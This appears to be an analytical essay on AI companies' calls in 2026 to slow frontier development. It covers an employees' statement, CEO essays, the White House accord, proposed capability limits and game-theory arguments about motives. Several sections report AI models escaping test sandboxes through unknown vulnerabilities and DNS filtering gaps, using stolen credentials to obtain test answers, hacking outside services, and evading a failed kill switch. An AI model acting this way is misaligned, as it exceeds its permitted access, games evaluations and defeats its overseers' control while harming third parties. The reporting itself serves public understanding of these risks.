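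The best way to assess researchers who take jobs at companies is to compare what they argued before and after. In Karnofsky's case, the evidence is mixed. He says that by February 2026 he had been pushing for the changes in version 3 for about a year, so he began soon after he joined the company full-time. But he had already been advising it for some months, and the METR proposal he worked on in 2023 contained an escape clause. He also gives reasons that outsiders can partly check, such as the ambiguous biological tests. His critics quote an earlier essay in which he described commitments to delay AI development "if needed". He replies that the same essay recommended escape clauses and that he had always hoped such commitments would lead to regulation. His emphasis did change, and he had some new evidence to justify the change.

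A simpler test for evaluators is whether they can publish damaging findings and still get access the next time. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. If it ends the companies' right to withdraw silently and those with the worst results still take part, METR will have shown it can be independent without losing access.

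## July to December 2026: AI companies call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, less than seven months after the company had dropped its promise to pause. The heads of three rival companies agreed within hours. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice, for two weeks in the summer and for a shorter time in September. Safety researchers had wanted something like this for years, but their arguments were only part of the reason the companies acted. Even so, by early December no company had accepted a lasting limit on how fast it could improve its models.

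### The employees' statement

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, so each generation can build the next one faster. The signatories thought society might need "the option to buy time". But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

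They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). A few went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI would grow like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

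The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. The number soon rose to 1,171, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in early August. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google.

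### The summer's incidents and OpenAI's two pauses

A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan reports that the models involved were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

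Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026). In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that new models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test.

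In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that immediately after the attack it had stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

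The pause had real downsides, but it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still expected a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

On 20 September a research model escaped again, using a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. Beijing Business Today reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its latest models, though customers could still use ChatGPT. It said it would not restart the training run in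 which the model had escaped. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### The calls of 12 September

By the time of the second escape, the heads of the leading companies had already called for restraint. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki had said he hoped the industry would slow down. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee and had since left, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a similar warning. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause.

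Amodei published his essay at 10 the next morning, and the heads of other AI companies replied the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right" at 11 am. Altman agreed at 12.30 pm. At 7 pm Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of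 damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

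Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI also agreed to it, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to have enough time to make their models safe and outsiders to have enough time to confirm it.

### The White House accord and the proposed limits

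President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown within days because he feared losing ground to China. On 29 September, however, AI companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline limits how fast a company may improve its models, so Trump could support both while still opposing a slowdown.

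On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal resembles METR's 2023 scheme, except that the companies would use the same thresholds.

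They would also need a shared measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. That would be perverse, since OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning in August. The public exchange between the two rivals was at least about a specific number that both could calculate.

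The table separates what the companies said from what they did.

| Step | Kind | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, 28 July | Words | None; it is a request to the US government |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Temporary acts | Delayed some training by weeks, and the largest planned run by longer |
| Company heads' calls, 12 September | Words | None directly |
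| Embedded evaluators, from September | Continuing voluntary commitment | None directly, but they could help verify a slowdown |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary commitments with deadlines | None required by the December and January deadlines |
| Capability limits, 30 November to 4 December | Words | None until companies agree on a measure and a limit |

Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, Beijing Business Today reports. Nobody outside the companies could force them to keep these promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026),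 but none had become law.

### Why each company waits for the others

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down for a year. If both race, each earns $50 billion. If both slow down, each earns $40 billion. If only one races, it takes most of the customers and earns $80 billion, while the other earns $10 billion. If neither races, there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each company $400 billion, and each company that races adds 4 percentage points to that chance.

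The table gives the expected result for each company in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of a disaster.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 32, B: 32 | A: −14, B: 56 |
| A races | A: 56, B: −14 | A: 10, B: 10 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together. But each is $24 billion better off racing, whatever the other does. So they both race, and each ends up with $10 billion instead of $32 billion.

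A fine of more than $24 billion for racing would solve the problem if the authorities always caught the offender. If they caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to be more than $48 billion. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification, even though evaluators don't slow development by themselves. A rival outside the agreement limits how much its members can slow down. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will overtake them.

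The example also suggests when a company should slow down alone. If A does so, it gives up $40 billion in earnings and lowers the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points. That would be worth it if a disaster cost A more than $1 trillion, and anyone who fears human extinction presumably puts the cost far higher. So a company that fears extinction but won't slow down alone must either think its restraint would hardly reduce the risk, because somebody else would soon build the same thing, or be putting its own position first. Companies naturally give the first reason. It is plausible over several years but much less so over a few weeks, and OpenAI did pause alone for a few weeks.

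The example leaves out people who own no part of either company, though they would suffer most of the damage from a disaster. Two companies could agree on a pace that suits them both but is far too fast for everyone else.

### The comparison with 1974

EconoTimes compares the calls with the Asilomar meeting of 1975, and argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The biologists also had a collective action problem, since anyone who broke their 1974 moratorium could have published first. But they had much less to gain than AI companies do, and most of them depended on one funder, NIH, whose power to withhold grants later worked like the fine in the example.

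The common funder doesn't fully explain why the moratorium held, because it held for months before NIH had any rules to enforce. Some of the biologists who called for it were giving up experiments of their own, whereas the people who signed the July statement gave up nothing by doing so. AI companies also have more to gain than the biologists did from continuing while others slow down. Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion.

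No single body funds frontier AI the way NIH funded molecular biology. The closest substitute is probably control over computing power, because advanced models need scarce chips and enormous data centres. EconoTimes sees this control as governments' real leverage. A government that could cut off a company's chips would have more power over it than NIH had over Berg, but this would lead to a slower pace only if the government wanted one.

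### Four explanations and the dates

The security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face attack and again within days of the September escape, each time the kind of work that had gone wrong. Altman told reporters that the July attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But the incidents don't explain everything. Axios reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Amodei's essay came more than seven weeks after the disclosure.

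Safety researchers had been making the case for much longer, but argument alone had not been enough. Campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, when Amodei thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He now thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. New evidence seems to have persuaded him more than the old argument did, but researchers strongly influenced how he understood that evidence. He linked his description of the agents to METR's investigation, published on 26 August, and named METR as the kind of evaluator he wanted inside companies. If nobody had been arguing for slower development, the companies would probably have treated the attack as a security failure, fixed their test environments and carried on. It is harder to say how much outsiders persuaded Amodei himself, since he has worked on AI risks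 since 2016.

The threat of regulation fits the September calls well. Senator Bernie Sanders was already threatening action when OpenAI announced its first pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), and he later proposed to ban the most advanced AI. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws called the incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Berkowitz notes that the calls came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Legislators' anger would explain why competitors all spoke on the same day and addressed Washington.

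But the threat of regulation isn't a fully separate explanation, because the researchers had helped to create it. On 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules, as his office announced in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). DuPont had faced a similar mixture of scientific findings and political pressure in 1988. Lawsuits can't have caused the September calls, because they came later. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five companies on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported that month. Their suit may have influenced OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, but no public evidence shows that it did.

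Commercial advantage explains the form of the proposals better than their dates. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. A company that is falling behind would like its rival to slow down. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have lost less than usual by delaying a training run. But it had been under this kind of pressure for months before the calls. The calls were also expensive. AI stocks fell in the following days, and Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

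### Is it a strategic retreat?

Sceptics argue that, even if the danger is real, the companies are using it to get rules that suit them. EconoTimes gives most of their reasons. A voluntary slowdown could delay strict laws such as Sanders's. Expensive safety standards, together with limits on chip exports, could stop smaller companies and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from catching up. The leading companies have spent enormous sums on their existing models and would welcome time to earn some of it back. And if progress is becoming harder because good training data and data centres are scarce, the companies could make themselves look better by saying that safety is the reason for slower results.

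Liu quotes online commentators who wondered whether other companies would learn to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition encourages recklessness but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning.

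The companies' past behaviour also counts against them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said on a panel in November that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. He now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Max Hodak, a technology executive on the same panel, objected that enforcing a pause would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

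OpenAI and Anthropic have answered some of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that strict rules should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups. He also argued that mandatory rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier companies now largely set their own. He endorsed four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said that the recent jump in capabilities had changed the company's view. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it took the first step he proposed without waiting for anyone else.

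Lehane's point about start-ups weakens the charge that the companies want to crush small American rivals. It doesn't apply to Chinese companies, which Amodei openly wants to keep behind by restricting their access to chips. He considers that a matter of national security, and it may well be, but it also helps Anthropic. The idea that the companies talked about safety to hide stalled progress now looks less plausible, since models kept improving fast throughout the autumn.

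By Sacks's test, the companies have done a little better than he seems to have expected. OpenAI stopped some training, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But neither has published a limit on its own rate of progress that would hold even if the other ignored it. A company that mainly wanted to avoid strict laws might have done the same. The coming months should make the companies' motives clearer. If a bill that would really limit the pace of AI development comes to a vote and the companies lobby to weaken it, the sceptics' case will be much stronger.

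### Can employees act as independent experts?

The employees' statement looks like the work of an epistemic community, with chief scientists from rival companies agreeing on a danger and a remedy. But unlike Haas's experts, who advise decision-makers, some of the signatories are decision-makers themselves. Amodei can slow Anthropic's training himself. When he asks the government for tools to slow down everyone, he acts partly as an expert and partly as an executive negotiating the terms on which his company will compete.

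Signing required little independence from junior staff. Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed, and Anthropic's employees made up 47 per cent of the list. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so OpenAI researchers who signed were endorsing a text that their employer already found acceptable. This may be why the statement does not demand that any company stop anything. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so some evidently saw a risk in signing. Recruiters and sales staff also signed, so the total overstates the expertise behind the statement.

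Shares are a less straightforward problem. Employees who hold them would probably lose money in a real slowdown, so a warning from them is more believable than one from a competitor or a campaigner. But the signatories asked only for the option to slow down, which costs shareholders very little and might even raise the value of their shares if the eventual rules protected the companies already in the lead.

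Insiders' testimony is most useful on matters that only they can see, such as how much of a company's research is already done by AI. They have an obvious interest in who should set the pace and how strictly, and outsiders can judge those questions about as well. People can say more after they leave. Coxon gave his starkest warning after leaving Anthropic. Hendrycks advised several AI companies on safety until a few hours before he called for an indefinite pause, which suggests that he or the companies thought it would be hard to do both. More encouragingly, Hubinger repeated Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic.
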